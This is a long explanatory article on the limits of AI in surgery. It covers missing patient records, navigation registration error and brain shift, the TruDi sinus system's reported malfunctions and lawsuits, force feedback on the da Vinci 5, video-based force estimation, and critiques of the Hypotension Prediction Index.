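| Cirrhosis (a scarred liver) | Convert to open surgery if the dissection stalls | A large wound adds to the risk of bleeding and liver failure, so removing part of the gallbladder through the small incisions is often safer |
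| Radiotherapy to the abdomen | Sew up a small tear in the bowel and carry on | Irradiated bowel heals poorly and the repair may leak, so the surgeon may cut out the damaged length |

Some of these facts have visible signs that a program could learn to recognise. A cirrhotic liver usually looks knobbly, and bands of old scar tissue are easy to see once the camera is inside, but a blood thinner has no visible effect until something bleeds.

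### One image, two patients

Suppose two 50-year-old women are having their gallbladders removed. In each operation, the surgeon injects dye into the cystic duct and takes an X-ray. The two X-rays look the same, with a 6 mm stone low in the main bile duct. A program that reads the X-rays finds the stone both times. It has learned from what most surgeons did next, so it advises finishing the operation and leaving the stone for an endoscopist to remove.

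This is a sound plan for the first woman. Within a few days, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through her mouth and stomach to where the bile duct opens into the gut, and pulls the stone out.

The second woman had a gastric bypass eight years ago. The surgeon made a small pouch from the top of her stomach and joined it to the bowel further down. A camera that enters through her mouth often can't reach the bile duct now, because it has to travel down one length of bowel and back up another. Her current surgeon therefore has a strong reason to take the stone out now, through the cystic duct or by opening the main duct, or at least to settle on another route before closing.

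The program read both X-rays correctly. Training it on another ten thousand X-rays would not have helped, because the X-rays don't show the difference between the women. If one patient in fifty has had a bypass and the advice suits everyone else, an average accuracy of 98% would hide the fact that the program is wrong for nearly every bypass patient.

### Why the software lacks these facts

The hospital often has the missing information on file, but in many operating rooms the camera equipment has no link to the patient record. A program attached to that equipment receives video frames without even the patient's name. To connect the two, the hospital has to match each video to the right record, in time to be useful, across products from different companies.

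In *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 publications and found fewer AI applications for use during surgery than before it. The reasons they give include the availability of data and the difficulty of fitting software into the team's work. Only eight of the 55 were primary studies, so the review largely summarizes other reviewers' views. In *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2026) also list poor data exchange between systems as an obstacle to AI in surgery on the brain's blood vessels.

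Much of the history is in free text. A patient's gastric bypass might appear in one letter as "RYGB 2018", the abbreviation for the most common type, and in another as "previous weight-loss op", while a third letter has "no relevant surgical history", copied from a 2015 note. The record may also lack care the patient received elsewhere. If she had the bypass abroad or at a private clinic, her surgeon may learn of it only by asking her or noticing the scars.

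The gap between video and records affects training too. To protect patients, developers usually strip names from surgical video before sharing it. Unless somebody has kept a link to the patient's record, a program trained on the video can't learn how an earlier bypass or a blood thinner should change its recommendations.

Regulators also tie a program to particular inputs, because they assess a device for a stated use. In July 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 3 of TruDi, a navigation system for surgery on the sinuses and the base of the skull. According to the clearance document, which Innolitics reproduces, the system shows the tip of an instrument on a CT or MR scan. It does not use drug lists or operation notes. To add them, a maker would have to test the new version and might need a new clearance.

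### Absent, wrong or unused

The bypass may not be in the record at all. Connecting the hospital's computers won't help then, so somebody has to ask the patient. Software can make the gap worse by treating an empty field as a "no".

The record may also be wrong. A clerk might have mistakenly entered a sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that narrows the stomach but leaves the usual route to the bile duct open. A program with full access to the record would then advise leaving the stone, perhaps with more confidence than a program with no history. A drug list may also be out of date. If it still included a blood thinner that the patient stopped five days ago on the surgeon's instructions, a program that relied on the list would advise unnecessary caution.

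Even when the record is correct and available, the model that produces the advice may use only the X-ray. This is the hardest fault for a surgeon to notice, because when a screen shows the history beside the recommendation, the recommendation appears to take it into account. Software that retrieves records during surgery could fill some gaps, but it can't fix wrong entries or make a model use accurate ones.

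Nowak (2025), in *Review of clinical problems and ongoing technical challenges*, proposes also giving gallbladder programs the patient's CT scans, or MRI scans of the bile ducts, as a starting assumption about her anatomy. This seems the right remedy for duct variants, since the scan may show a duct that the camera can't. But the scan shows her anatomy only as it was that day, while she was lying flat and no one was pulling on her gallbladder.

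### How registration works

A common way of carrying out registration, the step that aligns an earlier scan with the patient, goes as follows:

1. The patient has a CT or MRI scan before surgery. The team chooses markers that it can locate both on the scan and on the patient, such as stickers on the skin, screws in the bone or the corners of the eyes.
2. In the operating room, staff attach a tracker to the patient's head. Cameras or a magnetic field then follow the tracker and the instruments.
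3. Somebody touches each marker with a tracked probe, which gives the marker's position in the room.
4. The computer finds the rotation and shift that bring the markers on the scan as close as possible to the positions just measured. It does this by minimising the sum of the squared distances that remain.
5. The computer applies the same rotation and shift to the position of each instrument, and draws its tip on the scan.

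Some systems use many points traced over the face instead of separate markers, but the principle is the same. The computer works out where the tip would be on the scan, and the surgeon reads off the distance from there to the artery's recorded position. The computer never measures how far the tip is from the artery itself.

The fiducial registration error summarizes the distances that remain at the markers, or fiducials, after step 4. It is usually a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The computer can calculate it immediately, and many systems display it. But the surgeon needs the target registration error, which is the distance between the tip's true position and its position on the screen at the place where the surgeon is working. To measure this, researchers need a target whose position they know independently, such as a point in a plastic model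 or an extra marker left out of the calculation. Such a target is seldom available during an operation.

### How a good fit at the markers can hide an error at the target

If the scalp slides 4 mm and carries all the markers with it, the computer can still match the markers with zero error, even though the whole map is 4 mm off.

Random errors cause a subtler problem. Suppose that staff touch *N* markers, spread evenly in all directions at a distance *R* from their common centre, and typically miss the true position of each by a distance *e*. At a target that lies a distance *D* from that centre, the typical error is about:

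*e* × √[(1 + *D*² / *R*²) / *N*]

With four markers 5 cm from their centre and a typical error of 2 mm in locating each one, the error is 1.0 mm at the centre and 2.6 mm at a target 12 cm away. The typical error left at the markers is 1.4 mm, so a surgeon who assumed the same error at the target would underestimate it by nearly half. The extra error comes from rotation, because a slight tilt of the map hardly shows near the markers but moves distant points much further.

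This is a simple case of a formula that Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer published in 1998. In 2009 Fitzpatrick showed that, when the marker errors are random and independent, the error at the markers is not correlated with the error at the target. So if staff register the same patient twice with the same markers, the attempt with the lower marker error is no more likely to be the more accurate one at the target.

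The clearance document for TruDi, a commercial system, reports that the system located instruments to within about 0.55 mm on a test bench, where the makers compared its readings with those of a very precise robot. The error was 1.2 mm when testers went through the whole procedure, including registration to a CT scan. The specification is 2 mm as a root mean square, so individual readings can be further out. These are all laboratory figures, because the FDA did not require clinical data to clear this version.

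Other parts of the software can introduce errors even when the registration is good. In September 2023, Medtronic warned hospitals about a fault in some of its StealthStation navigation systems that could shift surgical planning data to an unintended location, according to the FDA's recall notice. Two years later, another company, Surgical Theater, recalled imaging software because it could misalign one layer of images with another (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-0323-2026*, 2025).

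### Brain shift and moving organs

Registration of this kind treats the head as rigid. The skull nearly is, but the brain is soft and floats in fluid. When the surgeon opens the skull and the membrane beneath it, fluid drains away and the brain sags under its own weight. The brain may also swell, and when the surgeon removes a tumour, the surrounding tissue moves into the space it leaves.

These movements can be much larger than the registration errors. In 1998, Roberts and colleagues measured the surface of the brain in 28 operations and found that it had moved about 1 cm on average, mostly in the direction of gravity. Two years later, Nimsky and colleagues used MRI scans taken during surgery and found shifts of up to 24 mm at the surface. The deep edge of the tumour had moved more than 3 mm in 66% of their patients.

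Repeating the registration would not reveal that the brain has shifted. The markers are on the skull or the skin, which have stayed in place, so the computer reports the same small error while the screen shows the tumour a centimetre from its real position. Surgeons can catch some errors by touching a known landmark and checking that the screen shows it in the right place, but this can't detect brain movement if the landmark is on bone.

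*The Role of Mixed and Augmented Reality in Medical Visualization* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams have used new MRI scans during surgery to correct for brain shift, though cost, scanning time and the need for special facilities keep this uncommon. Ultrasound is faster and can follow tissue as it moves, but its images are poorer and harder to interpret.

Old scans are harder to use as maps in the abdomen. The liver moves with every breath, often by a centimetre or more. In a gallbladder removal, the team also inflates the abdomen with gas and pulls the gallbladder up over the liver, which drags the ducts with it. An outline of the ducts copied straight from the scan would be in the wrong place before the surgeon had cut anything.

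The scan can still be very useful, because some of its information stays true when the anatomy moves. For example, pulling on the gallbladder moves an extra duct that joins the cystic duct, but the two ducts stay connected. If the scan shows the extra duct, the surgeon knows to look for it and can then find it by dissection. Information about disease goes out of date more easily. In the three weeks since a scan, a stone may have passed into the gut, or the patient may have had a new attack of inflammation.

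### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The sinuses are hollows in bone and keep their shape, so they suit scan-based navigation better than the brain or liver. But they leave little room for error. At the back of the nose, the bone between the sphenoid sinus and the carotid artery can be less than a millimetre thick, and TruDi's specification allows a typical error of 2 mm.

TruDi's magnetic field induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument, and the computer uses that current to calculate the tip's position. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movement. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would also use machine learning.

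Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared the reports that the FDA received before and after Acclarent added AI to TruDi. In the about three years that TruDi was on the market without AI, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

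Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening, and the same surgeon performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's suit claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's suit claims that Acclarent was content with a goal of 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these allegations.

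Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. In Integra's view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. They often lack detail, the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident, and the agency warns that they can't establish blame on their own. Reuters also does not give the number of operations in either period, so the rate of reports per operation is unknown. Reports rose from about three a year to about 25 a year, but the rate would be the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after the change. A new product can grow that much, but the increase in reports is large enough that somebody should check.

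TruDi's instruments also had faults that could make the screen show the tip in the wrong place even without AI. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle* describes a recall in March 2019, more than two years before the AI announcement, of three batches of suction instruments that made the system show the tip at the wrong angle. In November 2021, weeks after the announcement, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021). The recall notice listed damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. Acclarent also recalled a version of the software that showed the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place, according to FDA records. Such faults could have contributed to the rise in reports.

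It isn't clear whether the AI helped show where the instruments were. According to Reuters, Acclarent says the machine learning labels parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest usable route between two points the surgeon has picked. The clearance document says the position of the instrument's tip comes from magnetic tracking and registration. If that describes the whole system, an error in the displayed position would more likely come from the tracking, the registration or the instrument than from the AI. The AI could still have misled a surgeon by mislabelling a structure or suggesting a bad path, and the update that added it could have introduced an ordinary software bug.

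The lawsuits have not yet settled the question. In the appeals court opinion *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker (2024) writes that Ralph wanted to know, before suing, whether her injury came from negligence by the surgeon or the doctor monitoring her nerve signals, or from a defect in the device, particularly in its AI. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A wrong position on the screen would explain that, but so would the surgeon losing his bearings for another reason. The court refused to let her question Acclarent under oath before filing suit because she had not shown why she needed to.

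An investigator would need the scan, the registration data, the recorded path of the instrument and a log of which software functions were switched on. With those, the investigator might be able to tell whether the map was wrong and whether the AI contributed to the error. Some of the evidence in the Texas cases, including the surgeon's records, is under a protective order, and Reuters could not review it.

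## What do surgeons learn by touch, and can sensors supply it?

Surgeons also learn about tissue by pressing, pulling and squeezing it. Little of what they feel is captured in images or the patient's record, so a program with access to both would still lack most of it. A surgeon with a hand in the open abdomen feels a great deal, but one who operates through a robot may feel nothing and so lack this information too.

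### What surgeons feel

| What the surgeon feels | Example | Decision that may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | A hard lump below the surface of a soft lung | Cut out a piece of lung that looks normal |
| Texture | A gritty lymph node | Send the node to the laboratory |
| Pulsation | A beat under a layer of fat | Find the artery before cutting the fat |
| Tension | Tissue starting to give as a knot tightens | Stop pulling before the stitch tears out |
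| Mobility | A gallbladder that won't slide over the bowel beside it | Leave part of the gallbladder behind so as not to tear the bowel |
| Resistance | Layers that part easily, then stop parting | Change direction, because the instrument has probably left the natural plane between the layers |

Most of these sensations depend on what the surgeon does to the tissue. Stiffness, for example, is roughly the force applied divided by the distance the tissue gives way. Suppose a push of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, dents healthy liver by 5 mm but a spot beside it by only 1 mm. The spot is five times as stiff and may be a tumour, but a sensor that measured only force would read 1 newton in both places. A fingertip senses force and movement together. It also senses how pressure varies across the skin, which lets the surgeon feel the edge of a lump.

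### Finding tumours by hand and by scan

Surgeons who remove cancers that have spread to the lung have long disagreed about whether to open the chest and feel for nodules that the scan missed. Eckardt and Licht tested this in a 2014 study. CT scans of 89 patients showed 140 suspicious nodules. One team searched for them through small incisions and found 122. A second team, which did not know the first team's results, then opened the chest, felt the lung and found 67 unexpected nodules. Of these, 22 were metastases, two were new lung cancers and 43 were benign.

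Touch therefore found 24 extra cancers, but nearly two-thirds of the extra nodules were false alarms. *Role of VATS-US in identifying and characterizing pulmonary nodules*, a review of ultrasound in keyhole chest surgery, gives false-positive rates of 13–48.5% for palpation through an open chest and a detection rate of up to 100% for solid metastases. That detection rate is probably too high, because any metastasis that both the scan and the surgeon's hand missed stayed in the lung, and no pathologist could count it as missed.

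The bowel allows a fairer test, because the surgeon removes a length of it that a pathologist can then search. Neuroendocrine tumours of the small bowel often start in several places at once. *Surgery and Perioperative Management in Small Intestinal Neuroendocrine Tumors*, a review, reports that scans before surgery miss multiple tumours in more than 60% of patients, so the surgeon must feel the entire small bowel. Pathologists still find more tumours than the surgeons felt. The scans also miss about half of liver metastases.

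Support for palpation is strongest in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer whose lung metastases can contain calcium and so feel hard even when tiny. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Pediatric Solid Tumors* reports that CT undercounts these metastases in up to 35% of cases. Opening the chest to feel the lungs remains the recommended approach for this cancer, though *Survival outcomes and surgical morbidity based on surgical approach to pulmonary metastasectomy* describes continuing controversy over this approach.

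Finding more metastases may not help patients live longer. *Thoracoscopic lung metastasectomies* puts the extra malignant nodules that palpation finds at about 20%, but calls their clinical significance unknown. Early data showed no clear difference in survival between open and keyhole surgery. This weakens the case for open surgery but doesn't settle the matter, because surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for one of the approaches.

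Ultrasound during surgery has made touch less important, especially where the surgeon can reach the organ with only a fingertip or an instrument. The review of keyhole chest surgery describes a study by Khereba and colleagues in which surgeons found 93.5% of lung nodules with ultrasound, 40% with a finger, 38% by sliding an instrument over the surface, and 27% by looking. A program with only the camera image would have the same view that revealed 27% of the nodules. Surgeons can also hold an ultrasound probe against the liver to find tumours too deep to feel.

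### How touch declines from open surgery to robotic surgery

In laparoscopic surgery, a long, thin instrument separates the surgeon's hand from the tissue. *Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On* explains that friction and slack in the instrument, friction in the port, and the resistance of the abdominal wall blur the feel of the tissue.

These extra forces matter because people notice a change in force only when it is large enough relative to the force already present, a rule known as Weber's law. Suppose a surgeon can notice a change of 10%, and friction and the abdominal wall contribute 4 N. The tissue then has to push back at least 0.4 N harder before the surgeon feels any difference. If the surgeon pressed with a bare finger at 1 N, they would notice a change of 0.1 N.

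Robotic surgery removes the mechanical link altogether. The surgeon moves a pair of hand controls at a console, and motors move the instruments inside the patient. Most robots have sent no sense of force back to the controls. *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* reviews 19 early studies of da Vinci, a surgical robot made by Intuitive. Researchers reported the loss of touch as a problem in 16 of them, and in five they linked it to a higher risk of tissue injury.

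Surgeons who can't feel the tissue learn to judge force by watching how far it stretches, how it changes colour and how a thread pulls on it. This works less well for steady forces, such as the pull of an instrument holding an organ aside, because nothing in the picture changes.

At a console without force feedback, the surgeon has little more tactile information than a program analyzing the same video. The surgeon does know which movement they intended, and can tug gently on the tissue to see what moves. But they cannot cite how the tissue felt as a reason to reject the program's advice.

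### What the da Vinci 5 measures

The da Vinci 5, which reached the US market in 2024, restores some of the missing sensation. Its force-feedback instruments contain strain gauges, sensors whose electrical resistance changes as the material under them bends. The computer converts these changes into forces along three axes, *F*ₓ, *F*ᵧ and *F*_z, with a total of:

*F* = √(*F*ₓ² + *F*ᵧ² + *F*_z²)

Motors in the hand controls then push back against the surgeon's hands. The surgeon can set this feedback to low, medium or high, or switch it off. The sensors take about 1,000 readings a second, according to the company text in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe*.

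The readings cover pushing and pulling, but not grip. When the jaws squeeze tissue, they press on it from opposite sides and the two forces largely cancel, so the sensor can show almost no force while the jaws crush the bowel. The instruments do not convey texture either. They can convey the rising tension on a stitch, and a computer could estimate stiffness from the force and the distance the tip has moved.

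Other robots do let surgeons feel how hard the instruments are gripping. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, tested the Saroa, a Japanese robot driven by air pressure. When six people used it to move grains of puffed rice, their mean grip force fell from 2.14 N without feedback to 0.63 N with it. Four of them also gripped more gently with feedback when operating on pig lungs.

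Several studies have measured force on the da Vinci 5 during real operations, and the table below gives results from two. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) covers 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. Intuitive supplied the data and some of the authors. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) covers 13 rectal cancer operations by one surgeon at a Japanese hospital and lists no Intuitive authors.

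| Feedback setting | Chest surgery: median force | Rectal surgery: mean force while holding tissue still | Rectal surgery: median peak force while pulling tissue for dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.79 N | 3.07 N | 36.19 N |
| Low | 1.67 N | 2.58 N | 18.82 N |
| Medium | 1.45 N | 2.03 N | 10.06 N |
| High | 1.32 N | Not used | Not used |

In the chest operations, the median force was 26% lower with feedback set to high than with it off. But the surgeons chose their own settings, and some may have turned the feedback down for tasks that needed a strong pull. In the rectal study, feedback was off for the first three operations, so the surgeon had more practice with the robot in the later ones.

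The rectal peaks are the least reliable figures in the table. The instrument recorded about 82 minutes per case with feedback off and 25 minutes with feedback on medium, and a longer recording is more likely to include a high peak. This could explain the difference in peaks, which Nishi and colleagues suggest is due to feedback acting as a "safety brake". The peaks are also hard to reconcile with Kneuertz and colleagues' statement that the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 N.

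Experiments give better evidence that the feedback itself makes the difference. Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, randomly assigned 29 novices to sew pig tissue with or without feedback, and concluded that it improved their suturing. Intuitive staff co-wrote this study too. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* cites a meta-analysis of 56 robotic surgery studies in which touch feedback lowered average and peak forces, so feedback probably does make surgeons gentler. The benefits were greatest among less experienced surgeons.

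### Does less force mean less injury?

When Intuitive announced the da Vinci 5, it claimed that its force feedback could reduce the force on tissue by up to 43%. Nobody has yet shown that this reduction leads to fewer injuries.

*A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) compared feedback settings in 68 operations to remove part or all of the colon. The settings made no significant difference to how soon patients' bowels recovered or how long they stayed in hospital. Average stays were only 1.4 days, which left little room for improvement, and 68 patients are far too few to detect a change in rare injuries. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces Real-Time Surgical Insights for da Vinci 5*, a reprint of a company announcement, presents the same result as evidence that feedback can reduce force "without negatively impacting primary outcomes". The result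 is equally good evidence that the feedback brought patients no measurable benefit.

Researchers also know little about how much force is too much. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment in dogs in which a grip of more than 2 N damaged the lung and liver more than other organs, and note that the average forces in their chest operations stayed below 2 N with force feedback set to medium or high. But the experiment measured grip, which the da Vinci 5 readings don't include, so a surgeon could pull with 1.3 N and still crush the lung between the jaws.

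Force feedback may even cause harm in some operations. The FDA still lists removal of the womb or of fibroids as a contraindication for the force-feedback needle driver, the instrument that holds the needle, because of a risk of vaginal bleeding serious enough to need readmission or another procedure. Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* describes the evidence as a trial of 53 patients without a control group, in which the gynaecology patients had two readmissions and one reoperation. Researchers compared these results with those of earlier robotic operations. Surgeons who felt the tension may have tied their stitches too loosely, but there were too few events to establish this.

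Clinical Trials Finder's *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments* lists an Intuitive-sponsored study of 200 patients that was still recruiting. The study is observational, so it will again be hard to separate the effect of the feedback from the surgeon's reasons for using it.

### Estimating force from video

Many surgical robots have no force sensors, and adding them can be expensive. Some researchers therefore try to estimate force from the camera image, as experienced robotic surgeons do. A program measures how far the tissue has moved, then converts that distance into a force using either a mechanical model of the tissue or a neural network trained on examples where a sensor recorded the force.

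In the simplest model, the force on tissue is *F* = *kx*, where *k* is the stiffness of the tissue and *x* is how far it has moved. If liver has a stiffness of 0.2 N per millimetre, a 5 mm dent takes a force of 1 N. If scarring has made the liver three times as stiff, the same dent takes 3 N. A program that used normal stiffness to calculate the force would still report 1 N, which is two-thirds too low, and the size of the dent would not reveal the mistake.

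Real tissue is harder to model because it usually gets stiffer as it stretches. In *Estimation of Tissue Deformation and Interactive Forces in Robotic Surgery*, Annamraju, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated deformation and stiffness separately, on an experimental test bed. Instruments also cause errors by hiding the tissue they touch. According to *Tracking-Aware Deformation Field Estimation for Non-rigid 3D Reconstruction in Robotic Surgeries* (2025), earlier neural networks ignored this problem and sometimes produced false estimates as a result.

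In *SurgeMOD*, De Iturrate Reyzabal, Malas and colleagues (2024) describe a program that learns how an organ tends to deform as breathing and the heartbeat move it, then uses this to estimate the force when an instrument touches the organ. The estimates matched a force sensor's readings on silicone models and on tissue outside the body. *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation* (2026) instead uses a stereo camera to track the tissue in three dimensions. The program was trained on pig colon outside the body and then tried on video of a live colorectal operation.

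In both projects, the test on surgical video was only qualitative. The estimates looked plausible, but a surgeon cannot tell from this whether they were wrong by 10% or by half. Force-sensing instruments can record the true force while the camera records the tissue, so developers could use them to measure the error in living patients, including those with scarred or inflamed tissue.

### From a measurement to a recommendation

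A robot with force sensors does not automatically give better advice about force. Three things have to happen first:

1. The instrument measures the force.
2. The measurement reaches the program that makes the recommendation.
3. The program has learned what that force means for this tissue.

The da Vinci 5 measures pushing and pulling forces. It relays the readings to the surgeon's hands and, since a software update that Intuitive (2025) announced, shows them on an on-screen gauge that covers 0–6.5 N. A separate program that colours safe and dangerous zones on the video receives these readings only if somebody connects it to the robot. The gauge also does not show how much force is safe. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* notes that surgeons often struggle to relate a force figure at the console to what is happening in the tissue.

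Force readings can be combined with video. *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* describes two prostate operations in which a team matched the da Vinci 5's force data to the video so that surgeons could review both afterwards. The report gives no validated thresholds for good or bad performance.

The third step is the hardest, because the same force can be harmless in one patient and dangerous in another. A 2 N pull might barely stretch a healthy gallbladder but tear an inflamed one. If the gallbladder is stuck to the bowel, the bowel may tear instead. To learn the difference, a program would need many force recordings, each paired with the tissue's condition and the patient's outcome, including leaks that appeared days later.

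Even then, a program trained on such data could easily attribute complications to high force when the real cause was the difficulty of the operation. In the study of 68 colon operations, the average force was 2.40 N in complex cases and 1.83 N in the rest. An alarm set at 2 N could therefore sound through much of a typical complex case without identifying the pull that was about to tear tissue.

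## What does the surgeon know about the wider situation that the system does not?

The people in the room often know more than images, records and force sensors can supply about why the patient's condition is changing, what the team can do about it, and what the patient wanted from the operation. The surgeon knows only part of this. The anaesthetist knows which drugs the patient has just received, and a nurse may be the only person who knows that the blood bank hasn't sent the blood yet.

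### Why the same low pressure can need different treatment

Programs that warn of falls in blood pressure have been through more randomised trials than programs that mark anatomy. Researchers generally define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who have hypotension during surgery are more likely to suffer kidney failure, heart damage or death afterwards, though this may be partly because sicker patients are more prone to low pressure.

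A simple formula gives the mean pressure:

*P* = *V* + *Q* × *R*

Here *V* is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, *Q* is the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute, and *R* is the resistance of the blood vessels. If *V* is 5 mmHg, *Q* is 5 litres a minute and *R* is 15 units, blood pressure is 80 mmHg. It falls to 65 either if the heart pumps only 4 litres a minute or if the vessels relax until *R* is 12, with *Q* still at 5.

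An editorial by Wijeysundera (2022) names blood loss, the surgeon's handling of tissue and the relaxing effect of anaesthetics on blood vessels among the causes of low pressure. The right response depends on which of them is at work:

| Cause | What happens | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Less blood returns to the heart, so it pumps less | Stop the bleeding and replace the blood |
| Anaesthetic drug | The vessels relax and resistance falls | Give less of the drug, or give a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the vessels |
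| Surgeon pressing on a large vein | Less blood returns to the heart, although the patient has lost none | Ask the surgeon to let go |

The shape of the pressure wave can help distinguish bleeding from a drug effect, because the size of each beat tends to vary more with the ventilator's breaths when the heart is short of blood. But bleeding and a squeezed vein both leave the heart short of blood, so they can produce very similar waves. The surgeon whose hand is on the vein can tell them apart at once.

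Treating the wrong cause of low blood pressure can do harm. If the surgeon is compressing a vein and the anaesthetist responds with a litre of fluid, the patient may have too much fluid once the surgeon lets go. A vasopressor can raise a bleeding patient's pressure, so the reading on the monitor improves while the blood loss continues.

### What the Hypotension Prediction Index measures

The best-known warning system is the Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means hypotension is more likely in the next few minutes. The system calculates the score from the pressure wave measured through a thin tube in an artery, usually at the wrist.

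Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, describe how the developers built it. They began with 3,022 features of the wave and more than 2.6 million combinations of features, and kept 23. The company has not published the list, but such features can include the steepness of the upstroke or the area under a beat. The index combines them by logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

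*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The alarm normally sounds at an index of 85. A high index means the recent wave resembles waves that came before hypotension in the training data. It does not identify the cause, so the team has to use other measurements to choose a treatment.

A trial by Habicher and colleagues in lung surgery shows how this can work. *Year in Review 2025*, a review of research on anaesthesia for heart surgery, sets out the steps that the team followed when the index reached 70:

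1. If the volume of blood per heartbeat varied by 12% or more, they gave fluid, and gave more only if that volume rose by at least 10%.
2. If fluid didn't help and the heart was pumping too little, they gave dobutamine, which makes it beat more strongly.
3. If the heart was pumping enough but the pressure was still 65 or lower, they gave a vasopressor.

These rules are sensible and use more information than the index alone. But a patient with a squeezed vein would probably get fluid at step 1, because the rules, as the review describes them, don't include asking the surgeon.

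### Does the index add anything to the current pressure?

The index looked very accurate at first. In the developers' test on outside data, it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 five minutes before hypotension. This means that, for a random moment before hypotension and a random moment without it, the index would be higher before hypotension about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

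Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the choice of examples inflated this figure. For moments without hypotension, the developers used the midpoints of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg throughout. The moments before hypotension could have any pressure. Every example with a pressure below 75 therefore came before hypotension, whereas a real patient at 72 often stays there or recovers. A program could get all the examples below 75 right by predicting hypotension every time, so training would do little to make it learn anything else from the wave in that range.

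Most of the eight later validation studies that the two critics examined seemed to have the same problem. In one that avoided it, Ranucci and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.768, though their study included just 77 episodes of hypotension.

Newer studies support the criticism. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (Mulder and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with plain pressure alarms in 100 patients. Hypotension followed 31.9% of index alarms and 32.9% of alarms set to sound when the pressure fell to 72 mmHg. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a 2025 review, cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and the current pressure. Sorting moments by the index therefore puts them in almost the same order as sorting them by pressure, so nearly any index alarm has an equivalent pressure alarm. According to *Hypotension Prediction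 Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, an index of 85 corresponds to a pressure of about 72–76 mmHg.

The developers argued in their original paper that some false alarms might be useful, because the pressure often dipped to between 65 and 75 afterwards. *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, a later reply by Davies, Sessler and colleagues, reanalysed data from earlier studies. Four of the index's original developers were co-authors. The team started from the index and looked forward 5, 10 and 15 minutes, rather than starting from episodes of hypotension and looking back. The forward method is closer to how an anaesthetist uses the index. They concluded that the index predicted hypotension well by either method.

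That reply deals with how researchers picked the examples, but the index could pass a forward test and still add nothing if the current pressure passed it equally well. The best evidence that the index adds something is an earlier comparison by Davies and colleagues, in which it had an AUC of 0.926 against 0.807 for pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that in this study the index's curve had the lopsided shape that biased selection produces, while the pressure's curve did not, and that the methods section doesn't explain the difference.

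Another defence is that an alarm can be right even if the pressure stays above 65. In an analysis of 1,683 patients, Davies and others also counted low heart output, low resistance and large variation between beats as instability. By this definition, 94.6% of alarms at an index of 85 were correct, but so were 91.4% of alarms at 50. This suggests that instability was common in these patients whatever the index value.

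The index therefore probably adds little information beyond the current blood pressure. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) are more critical in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*.

### What the randomised trials found

Even so, several trials found that patients had less hypotension when their anaesthetists used the index. Many report the time-weighted average, which researchers calculate by adding up how far the pressure was below 65 mmHg in each minute and dividing by the length of the operation in minutes. In a 200-minute operation, an average of 0.50 mmHg could mean ten minutes at 55 mmHg, and an average of 0.16 mmHg could mean about three.

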